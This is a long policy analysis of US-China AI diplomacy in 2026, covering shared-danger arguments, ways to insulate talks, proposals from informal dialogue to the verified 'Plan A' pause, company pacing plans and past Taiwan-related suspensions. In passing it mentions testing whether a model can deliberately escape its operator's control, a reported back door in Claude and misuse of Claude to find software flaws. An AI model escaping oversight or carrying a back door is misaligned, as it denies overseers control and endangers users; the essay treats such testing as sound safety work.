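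Even a short agenda would touch current disputes, because both countries already use AI security to justify restrictions. Xiao writes that, by early September, Washington had restricted imports of advanced Chinese humanoid robots on cybersecurity grounds, while a Chinese government database had reported a back door in Anthropic's Claude and the technology company Alibaba had banned its staff from using Claude. Delegates who discuss software flaws may end up discussing their own governments' accusations.

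Bessent gave the closest thing to an official version of this argument on 20 November. He told CNBC that the understanding that humans must take part in major military decisions had "nothing to do with competition" and that the contest for AI supremacy would not affect it. The claim had some support that week, since the new chip restrictions had not prevented the presidents from meeting. But a statement of principle requires no meetings, staff or exchange of information. The two governments can keep affirming it even when they are not talking, much as the nuclear statement of 2024 survived two years without talks. Cooperation on cyberattacks would take continuous work, and on that subject Bessent still spoke in terms of competition. AsiaOne reports that he said in the same interview that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead.

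### Whether shared danger keeps rivals talking

There is good evidence that some AI dangers do not depend on which country built the model. In September Anthropic described a Chinese-speaking group, including two people it identified as undergraduates at a university in Hunan, that had used Claude to find several previously unknown flaws in a major security product. The model was American, its users were apparently Chinese, and anyone the product protected could have been a victim. The shared-danger argument applies well to students, criminals and terrorists because neither government commands them.

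Much of what Chen Yixin fears fits Bessent's subject, non-state actors, less well. Chen listed six risks and put threats to China's political system first. On hacking, he wrote of "some countries and organizations" that could now attack at scale, which sounds more like the United States than a group of students. Beijing might want talks about that danger too, but they would concern American restraint, a subject on which Washington has much more to lose.

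The claim that neither government can contain the dangers alone is stronger now than it was in the spring, when only American companies had models like Mythos and Washington could do much by deciding who got access. Bloomberg Intelligence found that the gap between the best Chinese models and their American rivals on benchmark scores narrowed from about 15 per cent early in 2026 to about 3 per cent by October, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Each government increasingly depends on the care taken by laboratories it cannot regulate. That gives both a reason to talk, although they can still do plenty at home, such as patching software and testing their own companies' models.

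It is doubtful that shared danger will lead to lasting talks. Six months before proposing an agenda for the new dialogue, Xiao (2026), in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, conceded that common concerns about AI had "rarely translated into practical cooperation", because each side first asks whether a proposal helps the other. Xiao adds that Western governments tend to think that rules and openness build trust, while Chinese diplomacy treats trust as a condition for cooperating at all. If so, a quarrel would remove the trust Beijing wants before it talks. Xiao therefore proposes limited technical cooperation, which would aim to reduce the chance of miscalculation and would not presuppose trust.

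Climate talks are an awkward precedent for AI talks. Climate change threatens both countries and neither can stop it alone, yet China broke off climate talks in August 2022 because Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. American diplomats cite the episode in *MAD problem*, a magazine article on AI diplomacy, as an example of Beijing manipulating dialogue for political gain. Suspending talks on a shared danger can give one side leverage if the other wants the talks more. The two governments agreed to resume that November, when Biden met Xi in Bali. The episode is therefore evidence that a political shock could interrupt AI talks, and some evidence that they would later resume.

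ITIF, an American technology think tank, summarises an argument by Daniel Castro that Washington and Beijing could work together on technical AI safety as the Americans and Soviets did on nuclear safety, without sharing laws or ending their competition. Nuclear war was about as clear a shared danger as two states have faced. Even so, Soviet negotiators walked out of talks on medium-range missiles in November 1983, when new American missiles arrived in Western Europe. The two sides began new nuclear arms talks in March 1985, sixteen months later. In AI, a gap that long would stretch from the present back to before Mythos.

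The recent history of AI talks supports this. The dialogue lapsed in 2025 even though the dangers that experts had raised in Geneva remained, and the two governments returned to it only after one model frightened them both. Fresh alarm seems to bring them back. If so, the dialogue's prospects after a quarrel depend a good deal on whether both sides are frightened at the same time. Sullivan thought in May that Chinese urgency had risen. If it falls again while American officials remain worried, Beijing would feel less pressure to talk and could keep them waiting.

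The danger that officials will mistake a malfunction for an attack grows during a quarrel. As Xiao points out, this mistake is most likely when trust is low and they have little time to decide. The two governments would then have the most need to talk about accidents, even though they would be least inclined to talk about anything.

### Ways to protect the talks

Since shared danger may not be enough, supporters of the dialogue also want insulation, meaning arrangements that keep talks on one subject going while the governments quarrel over others. The present dialogue has some insulation by subject, since chip controls stayed out of the New York talks, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). The dialogue has much less insulation by venue, because the AI talks still share a channel with the trade talks. *Scoop* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported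 beforehand that rare earths would come up at the same meetings.

A working-level group could give the AI talks their own forum. Xiao proposes a joint technical working group that meets regularly and compares experience as models change. Matt Sheehan of Carnegie hoped in October that the next round would "turn this into a structured ongoing dialogue", China Daily reports. Specialists who test models have little to do with tariffs and could stay in contact while ministers were not speaking. Placing the group under technical agencies, with named contacts in each, would separate it further from the trade negotiators.

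A fixed calendar can help talks survive a quarrel because somebody has to cancel the next meeting to stop it, whereas talks that need a new invitation for each session can end simply because nobody sends one. A fixed calendar would probably have helped in 2025, when the first dialogue faded without a decision to end it. It would help less against a government determined to show anger, since cancelling a scheduled meeting is a convenient way to do so.

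Neither device removes the need for leaders' support. Because leaders can stop a working group, insulation helps mainly when they are content to let the specialists continue without consulting them. At the same October event, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, advised beginning with limited discussion of incidents already in the news. Leaders might accept such meetings more readily because they would find little to object to.

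Track 2 groups do not need an official invitation, and some have met for years. Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) describes a dialogue on AI that the Tsinghua centre and Brookings have run since October 2019. Another group, on the digital economy, met in Beijing for the eighth time in late October 2025, while official talks had lapsed. Its participants discussed AI, semiconductors and ways to increase communication between the governments, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025). China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a prize essay, goes further, arguing that joint research on AI governance intensified as official cooperation broke down.

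During a suspension, these groups can preserve working relationships and prepare material for officials to use later. The Brookings and Tsinghua experts have produced a bilateral glossary of AI terms, which would save the delegations some arguments about terminology. Sun suggests that Track 2 participants, who include retired officers, could work out which weapons besides nuclear ones should stay under human control before the governments take up the question. However, the groups did not prevent the official silence from lasting more than two years, and they cannot deliver a warning on a government's behalf. They are also vulnerable. Xiao reports that Chinese and American researchers have fewer and fewer chances to meet and need to know that attending will not make later travel harder, and therefore suggests holding some meetings online or in third countries.

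## How much to agree: informal talks, parallel national measures or a binding deal

How much harm a suspension would do depends partly on what the two governments have agreed. It could merely interrupt an exchange of views, or it could force each side to withdraw its inspectors from the other's data centres. Proposals in 2026 ranged from informal talks, with no signed commitments, to a treaty under which Washington and Beijing would jointly control the supply of AI chips. Their supporters disagree about how dangerous AI is and whether either side could catch the other cheating.

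### Talking without signing

The clearest case against a formal agreement is *AI Dialogue with China*, which the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, published a week before the May summit. R Street supports talks in which the two governments would compare their concerns about AI, set up crisis channels and work towards a shared view of military AI. They could adopt voluntary norms, but neither would promise to hold back its companies or have to reveal much beyond its concerns and its crisis contacts.

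R Street bases its warning on two treaties that, it argues, restrained the side that kept them. In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit the tonnage of their battleships. Japan withdrew in 1934 and built freely, after the others had spent years planning their navies around the limits. The Soviet Union stayed in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 while secretly building one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history.

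These cases support a narrower conclusion. Japan had to give two years' notice before the limits ended, so its rivals saw the exit coming, although two years is a short time to redesign a navy. The biological weapons treaty had no inspections, and the United States had already renounced such weapons in 1969, so the treaty can hardly explain American restraint. The Soviet case is good evidence against agreements that nobody can check, but weaker evidence against binding agreements in general.

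The argument therefore depends on whether anyone could check limits on AI. R Street thinks nobody could, because AI has "no equivalent of naval tonnage". Counting a model's parameters, the values it learns in training, reveals little about its abilities, and a research programme that follows the rules looks the same as one that breaks them. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) suggests that compute, the computing power companies use to train and run models, could serve as a measure. Inspectors could check the speed and memory of chips and how many are connected, and only a few companies own enough chips to matter. Compute is a fair equivalent of tonnage, which didn't measure fighting power exactly either. But developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same chips, so a limit on compute would restrain them less each year.

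R Street's reasoning also applies to the voluntary norms it favours. A government that complies while its rival doesn't is at the same disadvantage under a voluntary norm as under a treaty. During Xi's state visit to Washington in 2015, the two governments promised not to support the cyber theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage. Kimmel calls the promise short-lived and unenforceable, because neither side trusted the other to judge what counted as intent. R Street's best reply is that a government can drop a voluntary norm as soon as its rival ignores it, before its own industry has spent years planning around it.

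Since May the two governments have done roughly what R Street recommended and have signed no limits, but they have not followed its advice on staffing. R Street thought the Treasury should not set technical norms for AI safety, and feared that finance officials would accept binding targets because these look good at a summit. Bessent has not agreed to any so far.

### Safety in parallel

Matt Sheehan of Carnegie also thinks binding agreements "with real teeth" are probably out of reach for now, but he expects more from the talks than R Street does. His paper *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel". Each government would first make AI safer at home for its own security, regardless of what the other does. Officials would then warn each other of new threats and compare ways to detect and reduce dangerous abilities in models, while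 Track 2 groups would discuss less sensitive subjects. Each side would use what it learned to improve its own safeguards, without owing the other anything in return.

The two countries could learn from each other. American researchers have worked on the safety of frontier models for longer, and could explain how they test whether a model can design a new pathogen or deliberately escape its operator's control. China has spent four years building a system in which developers must register and test their models, and experts from industry, universities and government write the technical standards. Sheehan says this has not dramatically slowed Chinese innovation. He thinks Washington could learn from China's regulatory process without copying its censorship.

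This plan requires each side to reveal more than R Street's does. To limit the risk that lessons in testing help a rival build a dangerous ability, Sheehan favours sharing techniques that add much more safety than capability. His example is a method that would make a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable, which Americans should want even an adversary to adopt. Officials would have to make this judgement without such precise numbers, and hawks and safety researchers would often disagree about it.

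Even an exchange in general terms would show each side how seriously the other takes a risk. Without it, Sheehan argues, leaders will assume that the other country has abandoned safety to win the race. If a Chinese delegate said that Beijing was testing for a danger, American officials could not take the claim on trust, but they could ask how it was testing. A specialist can usually tell from the answer whether someone has done the work, so the talks would need to include specialists. Sheehan wants each side to be confident that the other understands the risks, which does not require trusting its intentions.

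The main objection is that parallel action covers only measures that a country would take alone. Testing models for pathogen risks barely slows development, and a government gains from it even if its rival does nothing. Delaying a powerful model for six months is riskier, because the rival may use the time to catch up. If the greatest dangers come from the pace of the race, parallel measures would not address them. Sheehan accepts that his approach may "prove insufficient", and says the governments would then have to adapt quickly. He treats binding agreements as a bonus, and thinks that officials who already understand each other's safeguards would be better placed to negotiate them. This approach is reasonable if there is time, but it also assumes that each government will see safety as in its own interest, which is hard to reconcile with Trump's remarks in September.

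### Beall's competition floor

Mark Beall, a former head of AI strategy at the Pentagon, argued during the May summit that American pressure had given Trump the leverage for an agreement. He proposed something much smaller than the grand bargain suggested by the title of his Townhall column, *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*. The presidents would acknowledge shared AI risk in one sentence of a joint statement. Each would then name an official with the power to build ways of coordinating on two dangers, the use of AI as a weapon and runaway AI. The United States would compete without restraint on everything else and tighten its export controls. Beall calls the line between coordination and competition a "competition floor". The two officials would have to tell each other about threats, but Beall does not ask either country to open its laboratories.

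Beall based his view on a trip to China. The Communist Party advisers and laboratory directors he met complained about American export controls, restrictions on remote access to computing power and trade blacklists, always in the same order. They then asked to move the conversation from competition to managed risk. Their complaints show that the restrictions hurt, but they are weaker evidence that Beijing will do more on safety while the restrictions stay, and Beall does not propose to trade them away. He also says the Geneva talks produced nothing because Washington had no leverage, but Washington had been restricting sales of advanced chips since 2022.

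Beall relies on the shared-danger argument to explain what China would gain, which implies that Beijing would cooperate without concessions in return. The September texts went further than Beall's single sentence, but neither government named the officials he wanted.

### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for a binding deal is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, published in July 2026. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) calls it "a recommendation, *not* a prediction". In its scenario, the United States makes only good decisions, while other countries behave as the forecasters think they would. The deal delays superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, from 2030 to 2040.

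In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the writer Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, explains how the two governments would get there without trusting each other. With the pause that the forecasters add, the plan runs roughly as follows:

1. Both countries declare their computing power and trace existing chips through sales records and the electricity that large data centres consume. The forecasters estimate that this would find 98.5 per cent of them.
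2. The few companies that design and make AI chips sell only to licensed customers, and auditors from both countries check the factories.
3. Owners move their chips to licensed data centres, where the other country's inspectors can see what the machines are doing. The monitoring technology would take one to two years to prepare.
4. Companies everywhere stop training new models for a time, by 2029 in the scenario, but can keep running the ones they have.
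5. After long negotiations, training resumes under a shared ceiling on capability, which both countries raise at the same rate.

Each side would have to reveal the location of nearly all its chips and much of its research. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* explains that frontier companies would publish their algorithms and give outsiders access to their models, but would not release the models' weights, the files needed to run a copy. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, says that data centres that only serve customers would stay private.

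Some of the checking would need no new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras as soon as a government let them into its data centres. Getting that permission is harder, and Kimmel notes that China hesitates to offer this kind of openness even in established areas of arms control.

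The forecasters think Beijing might agree because it shares some American fears and is losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position. That argument is less persuasive now than it was in July, because Chinese models have almost caught up on benchmarks and China has less reason to settle for a tie. It may still have reason to do so if its leaders think America's greater computing power will eventually decide the race.

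Critics also doubt that Washington could keep its side of the deal. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* objects that a president cannot simply reorganise the industry, since private owners hold the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls the money and courts hear the owners' claims. The essay adds that Chinese leaders might not want to delay AI that could strengthen the Party's power at home. The forecasters themselves expect leading AI companies to oppose the plan. Alexander replies that governments adopt drastic plans only in a crisis, and that somebody should have a good one ready. This answers the charge that the plan is naive about today's politics, but it does not show that Congress and the Politburo, if frightened, would choose the plan over racing harder.

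Some safety researchers want a longer halt. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, of MIRI, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict large training runs and dangerous research until AI development could proceed safely, while keeping existing safe applications available. The AI Futures Project fears that a long pause would collapse before anyone had solved the safety problems, so it wants to use the years of cooperation to build better models under supervision. The choice between the two plans depends largely on how long one expects the United States and China to keep to an agreement.

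### The companies' calls to slow down

Calls for restraint from within American AI companies in 2026 asked for less than Plan A but met the same difficulty over China. In July, employees of the leading companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that 1,224 of them asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. They wanted the option to slow down but did not ask anyone to do so yet. Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly vague. The employees also said that competition discourages every company and every country from slowing alone, and Sheehan's approach leaves that pressure in place. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had also discussed the "need" to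 slow.

In September, Dario Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies keep training models but improve them more slowly, so that safety work can keep up. Frontier companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access their own employees have, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Companies in democracies would then agree on common standards and limits on speed, with their governments' help. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible". Amodei thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

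The plan assumes that the United States can slow down and stay ahead. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would buy time without sacrificing the American lead, which he wants to protect with chip controls. Yet Anthropic's policy paper on AI leadership in 2028 says Chinese laboratories are "not far behind" in model intelligence, although democracies have a substantial lead in compute. The plan would therefore rely more on chip controls to hold China back as the United States slowed down further.

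It also assumes that Beijing might coordinate on these terms. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They propose that Washington use the threat of "throttling" to get a mutual deal. Beijing's first response to Amodei supports their premise. Stan reports that China's commerce ministry called his essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei admitted pacing would eventually need China's cooperation while openly seeking to widen the American lead.

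Distrust of those delivering the message made this worse. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) describes a popular blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Liu expects AI to program as well as he does within a year, but feels he must join the "cruel arms race" because other companies would continue without him. He objects to the race much as the American staff do, but he especially does not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI, and he thinks the best models should be open and cheap for everyone.

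American critics made the opposite complaint, as in Leavy's (2026) *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Whether pacing helps or contains China depends on how well the chip controls work, and critics in each country are likely to assume the plan hurts their own side. Plan A meets the Chinese objection by giving up the American lead. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier. This makes the deal fairer to China, but it also makes support in Washington much harder to win.

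At the end of November, Amodei (2026) welcomed the incident channel in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and again called for coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls". He rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reported on 7 December that Amodei would support a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China.

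Nothing suggests that the official talks have covered any of this. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the governments to discuss pacing in September, but neither government mentioned it in its published texts.

### What a suspension would interrupt

Suppose that Beijing halts all official AI talks for six months. The effects would differ a good deal between these proposals.

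| Proposal | What would stop | What could continue |
|---|---|---|
| R Street's informal talks | Exchanges of views | Each country's AI policy, which never depended on the talks |
| Sheehan's safety in parallel | Official threat warnings and comparison of tests | Domestic rules and testing, and Track 2 meetings |
| Beall's competition floor | Coordination between the two named officials | Competition and export controls |
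| Amodei's pacing plan | Attempts to coordinate with China | Outside evaluators and any limits on American companies |
| Plan A | Inspections and joint decisions on the capability ceiling | Whatever limits each side chose to keep without inspection |

Informal talks are the easiest of the three to suspend because the least is lost when they stop. Parallel measures have an advantage here, because the safeguards that protect people are national and stay in force while talks are suspended. But each side would gradually know less about what the other was doing, and might start to assume the worst again.

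A binding deal would give both governments a strong reason not to walk out, but it would also make a walkout more dangerous. Alexander cites New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, as a warning that Plan A might not last. Russia suspended the treaty in 2023 over Ukraine, and it expired in 2026. During the suspension, Russia said it would keep to the warhead limits but allowed no inspections. Missile forces change slowly, so each side could still estimate the other's fairly well. But an AI company can train a new model in months, and a country without inspectors might not learn of it until someone used it.

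Plan A would make both sides lose data centres if the deal collapsed. New Chinese data centres would be built in Canada, and American ones in Mongolia. If the deal ended, American and Canadian forces would move to seize the Chinese machines, and China would destroy them first. The same would happen in reverse in Mongolia. Plan A calls this "mutually assured compute destruction". The threat might deter a government from leaving for good, but it would make a temporary suspension dangerous. If Beijing sent inspectors home to protest against an American arms sale, Washington would have to decide quickly whether the deal had ended or was only on hold. A wrong guess could lead to the destruction of the data centres and end any chance of resuming the deal.

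If the pause collapsed and the computing hardware survived, the world could be worse off than before. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* warns that a failed pause can use up the political will for another and leave more computing power in place for a faster race. The forecasters worry less about the hidden 1.5 per cent of chips. They estimate that a secret project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from them, though that figure depends on their assumptions about how fast such a project could learn.

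Kokotajlo has since moved towards a plan that could start without a treaty. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, according to Rodriguez and Cox's write-up of the interview. A quarrel with Beijing would delay the invitation but leave the American rules in place. Kokotajlo argues that slowing American laboratories would also slow Chinese ones, because Chinese progress largely builds on American work. If that is wrong, or stops being true as Chinese laboratories improve, American companies would hold back during a suspension while their rivals caught up, and Congress would probably not tolerate that for long.

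## Whether a Taiwan crisis would end the talks

Beijing claims Taiwan, a self-governing democracy, as part of its territory and has threatened to take it by force. Washington does not recognise Taiwan as a country, but the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 commits it to supplying arms for the island's defence. A dispute over Taiwan is therefore the most obvious way the AI talks could suddenly break down, and Xi has encouraged that view. At the Beijing summit in May 2026, he called Taiwan the "most important issue" in the relationship and warned of "clashes and even conflicts", according to *Where's the beef?* (2026), a commentary from the Atlantic Council, an American think tank.

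History supports part of this prediction. Beijing has halted talks because of Taiwan at least four times since 2008, but it usually let others continue, and the longest breaks had other causes.

### Six breaks since 1999

Most of the evidence comes from military talks, which Beijing has suspended more often than any other kind. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Military Contacts*, a record that researchers for the US Congress kept until 2015, covers the cases up to 2010. The Christian Science Monitor gives the length of the 1999 and 2008 breaks, and Taipei Times (2010) gives the length of the 2010 break.

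| Trigger | Over Taiwan? | What stopped | What continued | Time to resumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 1999: NATO aircraft mistakenly bomb China's embassy in Belgrade | No | Military contacts, US Navy visits to Hong Kong, talks on China's entry to the World Trade Organization | Talks on compensation | About eight months for military contacts, four for trade talks |
| April 2001: a Chinese fighter collides with a US EP-3 reconnaissance plane | No | Most military exchanges, by Washington's decision | Exchanges that the US defence secretary approved one by one | About 20 months for formal defence talks |
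| October 2008: US arms package for Taiwan | Yes | Military exchanges | Cabinet-level economic dialogue | About five months |
| January 2010: another arms package | Yes | Some military exchanges and a visit by the US defence secretary | The annual Strategic and Economic Dialogue | More than seven months |
| August 2022: Nancy Pelosi visits Taiwan | Yes | Three military channels, and cooperation on climate, drugs, crime and the return of migrants | Economic contacts and leaders' meetings | About three months for climate, 15 for military and drug talks |
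| July 2024: US arms sales to Taiwan | Yes | Talks on arms control and non-proliferation | Other military contacts and leaders' meetings | None before Biden left office in January 2025 |

Taiwan accounts for four of the six breaks, including all four since 2008. But this count overstates the danger because it leaves out disputes over Taiwan that didn't interrupt anything important. In December 2025, for example, Washington approved a then-record $11.1 billion arms sale to Taiwan, according to eNCA's *What's holding up Washington's $14bn arms sale to Taiwan?* (2026), an AFP report. Trump still visited Beijing five months later.

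The longest breaks in US-China contact had little to do with Taiwan. Washington broke off military contacts after the Tiananmen Square crackdown of 1989 and resumed them only in 1993. It also limited contacts after the EP-3 collision, when Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld said that "it really wasn't business as usual". The gap in the AI dialogue began after the Geneva round of May 2024, and it appears to have lasted more than two years mainly because the Trump administration did not resume the talks when it took office. Even the 15-month break after Pelosi's visit was only partly about Taiwan. A Chinese surveillance balloon crossed the United States in February 2023, when relations had begun to recover. DePetris, an American foreign policy analyst, cites the balloon and the visit as examples of how officials who want better relations are "often at the mercy of events".

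Taiwan is therefore the most likely reason for Beijing to halt talks suddenly, but a much weaker explanation for why talks stay halted for years.

### Why Beijing suspends talks

Beijing can punish Washington over Taiwan by cancelling a meeting, with almost no harm to China. Its other options are less attractive, since trade restrictions also hurt Chinese companies and military action could start a war. When Beijing suspended military contacts in 2010, a Chinese scholar, Professor Yan, told The Christian Science Monitor that China had gained nothing from them. The contacts had not made Americans reconsider their arms embargo on China, their intelligence gathering along its coast or their arms sales to Taiwan.

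American officers have generally wanted military talks more than their Chinese counterparts have, because they see regular contact as a way to prevent accidents. A 1999 Center for Naval Analyses study, summarised by the Congressional Research Service, found that Chinese military leaders treated the relationship mainly as a political undertaking. Kurt Campbell, a former American official responsible for Asia, argued in 2014 that China deters opponents by keeping them uncertain, so its deterrent works better when the two forces know less about each other. On that view, Beijing might gain slightly from a suspension even if Washington ignored it.

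A suspension is also visible and easy to reverse. A spokesperson can announce it within days, which shows the Chinese public that the government has responded. Beijing can later offer to resume the talks and present the offer as a concession. The Congressional Research Service describes repeated cycles in which the Chinese military suspended contacts and then exploited the timing of its return. When contacts reopened in October 2010, the Taipei Times concluded that Taiwan's request for 66 new F-16 fighters was almost certainly on long-term hold, because Beijing would probably suspend contacts again if Washington approved it.

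Suspending talks may achieve more than Yan allowed. The German Marshall Fund's *A Holdup of US Arms for Taiwan*, by Bonnie Glaser and Noah Munk, counts four major disruptions in American arms sales to Taiwan in 21 years, one of which lasted from 2011 to 2015. These disruptions often happened because Washington worried about losing Beijing's cooperation. Fear of losing the talks probably restrained Washington, even though the talks themselves may not have.

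World Politics Review's *Global Insights* (2010) urged the Obama administration to accept a temporary suspension of defence talks, so that Beijing would learn that the talks gave it no leverage. The same advice would apply to talks on AI. If American officials call the dialogue a great achievement, they give Beijing more leverage when it threatens to stop it.

Chinese officials also say they suspend talks because arms sales destroy the trust that talks require. Xiao describes the same principle in Chinese diplomacy generally, and in 2011 Chen Zhou, a researcher at the Chinese military's main academy, applied it to the armed forces. The foreign ministry used similar language in 2024. Officials may be sincere about this and still have the tactical motive. If a suspension is a penalty, Beijing can lift it once it has made its point, but if Beijing believes that trust has gone, it may wait for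 the two leaders to meet. The break after Pelosi's visit ended through such meetings, with climate talks restored at one presidential summit and military talks at another a year later.

### What Beijing tends to spare

Beijing has been more careful about suspending talks it needs. Economic talks continued through all four of the Taiwan disputes in the table. In May 2010, four months after Beijing suspended military talks over arms sales to Taiwan, the two countries held their largest annual dialogue in Beijing, and the Pentagon sent two senior officials. Presidents also kept meeting, and Xi saw Biden in Bali about three months after Pelosi's trip to Taiwan.

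Practical work done with little publicity has also survived. Chinese warships joined the international effort against Somali pirates in December 2008, during a five-month suspension, and worked alongside the US Navy. China's military did not describe this as cooperation with the Americans, which may have made it easier to continue.

The exception is 1999, when Beijing also stopped negotiating to enter the World Trade Organization, which it badly wanted to join. But three Chinese citizens had died in the embassy, and crowds were attacking American diplomatic buildings. Beijing returned to the trade talks in about half the time it took to restore military contacts.

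Beijing has been more willing to halt talks on subjects where Washington was asking for help. In 2022 it stopped cooperation on climate, drugs and migrants, all of which American officials wanted to continue. The AI talks resemble these in that Washington proposed the incident channel and Bessent has set out most of the public agenda. But they also resemble the talks Beijing spares, because Bessent and He Lifeng hold them under the trade consultation mechanism.

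Sharing a forum with the trade negotiators makes the AI talks vulnerable to a tariff fight, but it probably gives them some protection in a quarrel over Taiwan. The separate technical working group that Xiao and others recommend would lose this protection. If American officials valued its meetings and no Chinese exporter depended on them, the group would be an obvious choice for Beijing to suspend. The case for a separate group therefore depends on whether a tariff fight or a quarrel over Taiwan seems more likely. A compromise would be to let specialists work between sessions but keep them formally under Bessent and He.

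### The understanding of November 2024

The best evidence that AI diplomacy can survive a dispute over Taiwan comes from the second half of 2024. In July, Beijing announced that it had halted talks with Washington on arms control and non-proliferation. Eight months earlier, the two governments had held their first formal talks on the subject in almost five years, according to The Spokesman-Review's *China suspends nuclear talks with the U.S. over Taiwan arms sales*. Foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian blamed continued American arms sales to Taiwan, and the State Department called the decision "unfortunate".

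Four months later, in Lima, Xi and Biden reached their understanding on AI and nuclear weapons. Beijing had stopped its diplomats' talks on nuclear arms, but Xi was still willing to make a statement on the subject. Senior commanders from the two countries had also held a video call in September.

This is good evidence that the leaders can agree on AI despite a quarrel over Taiwan. It is weaker evidence that regular talks would continue, because the understanding was only a few sentences long and required no further meetings. The AI delegations that had met in Geneva that May did not meet again.

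It is also unclear how far Taiwan caused the July halt. Kulacki (2024), in *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US*, notes that Lin had also mentioned other, unspecified American behaviour and had called mutual trust a "necessary condition" for such talks. The November 2023 round had disappointed both delegations. The Americans wanted to learn about China's nuclear plans and complained that they had heard nothing new. The Chinese saw no sign that Washington would give up what it called "strategic competition". An unofficial meeting in Shanghai four months later went little better, and one veteran Chinese participant said he had "lost heart". Kulacki thinks such reports very probably influenced the decision to suspend the talks.

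If so, Beijing already considered the talks useless and used arms sales as the occasion to drop them. The same could happen to an AI dialogue that produces little. Such talks give neither side much reason to walk out, but they are also the easiest to give up when Beijing wants to show anger about something else. Some evidence that the AI talks were useful to China would protect them better than a promise to keep politics out.

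### The arms package of 2026

The new dialogue has not yet faced a serious shock over Taiwan, largely because Washington has avoided causing one. This restraint began before the AI talks. In September 2025 a contributor to ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*, a discussion among China specialists, said the administration had recently effectively refused to let Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, pass through New York, stopped Taiwan's defence minister from visiting Washington, and not approved a $400 million arms package.

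The much larger package now pending is worth about $14 billion. It includes Patriot missiles, an automated command system and radar that covers every direction, all of which Taiwan wants for an air defence network called T-Dome. Congress informally cleared the package in January 2026, and Taiwan's parliament passed a $25 billion special defence budget in May. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump Shouldn't Give China a Veto on Taiwan Arms Sales* says the budget covers both this package and the one approved in December 2025. Trump has not formally notified Congress, which he must do before the sale can go ahead.

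The administration has given two explanations for pausing the sale. Hung Cao, the acting navy secretary, told a Senate hearing in May that the Pentagon needed the interceptors for the war with Iran, according to *New Arms and A Leg To Stand On*, a commentary from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank. Taipei said nobody had told it this. Trump gave the other explanation, calling arms sales to Taiwan a "very good negotiating chip" and saying he had discussed them with Xi "in great detail". The shortage of interceptors may well be real, but Trump's remarks make it hard to believe that Beijing's wishes played no part.

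Talking to Xi about arms sales to Taiwan also strains President Ronald Reagan's 1982 assurance to Taiwan that Washington had not agreed to consult Beijing about them. Critics object that Trump is getting very little in return, only what the Council on Foreign Relations calls "an illusory and fleeting stability".

Predictions that Trump would soon release the arms package have been wrong so far. On 4 August Michael McCaul, a senior Republican congressman, said Trump would soon send the package to Congress and that relations with Beijing would not affect arms sales, according to Focus Taiwan's *Trump to send US$14 billion Taiwan arms package to Congress* (2026). The package was still on hold at the end of September, but Taiwan's defence minister, Wellington Koo, said he had received no notice of changes to existing sales. ABC News' *Taiwan says US arms sales to island are unchanged* (2026),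 an Associated Press report, quotes Ma Chun-wei of Tamkang University in Taiwan, who expected both governments to put the issue aside while two more summits remained in 2026. The White House was still holding the package on 19 November, the day of the Shenzhen meeting, according to ABC News' *Xi tells Trump US must do 'the right thing' over Taiwan* (2026).

The presidents planned four meetings for the year, and only the mid-December one in Miami remains. If Ma is right about the motive, the reason for waiting will be weaker after that meeting.

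### What the presidents said about Taiwan

At all three meetings in 2026, Xi pressed Trump on Taiwan and Trump avoided a clear answer. After the Beijing summit in May, Trump told reporters that Xi felt very strongly about the island, but said, "I made no commitment either way". Secretary of State Marco Rubio said American policy had not changed. Trump then said he was "not looking to have somebody go independent".

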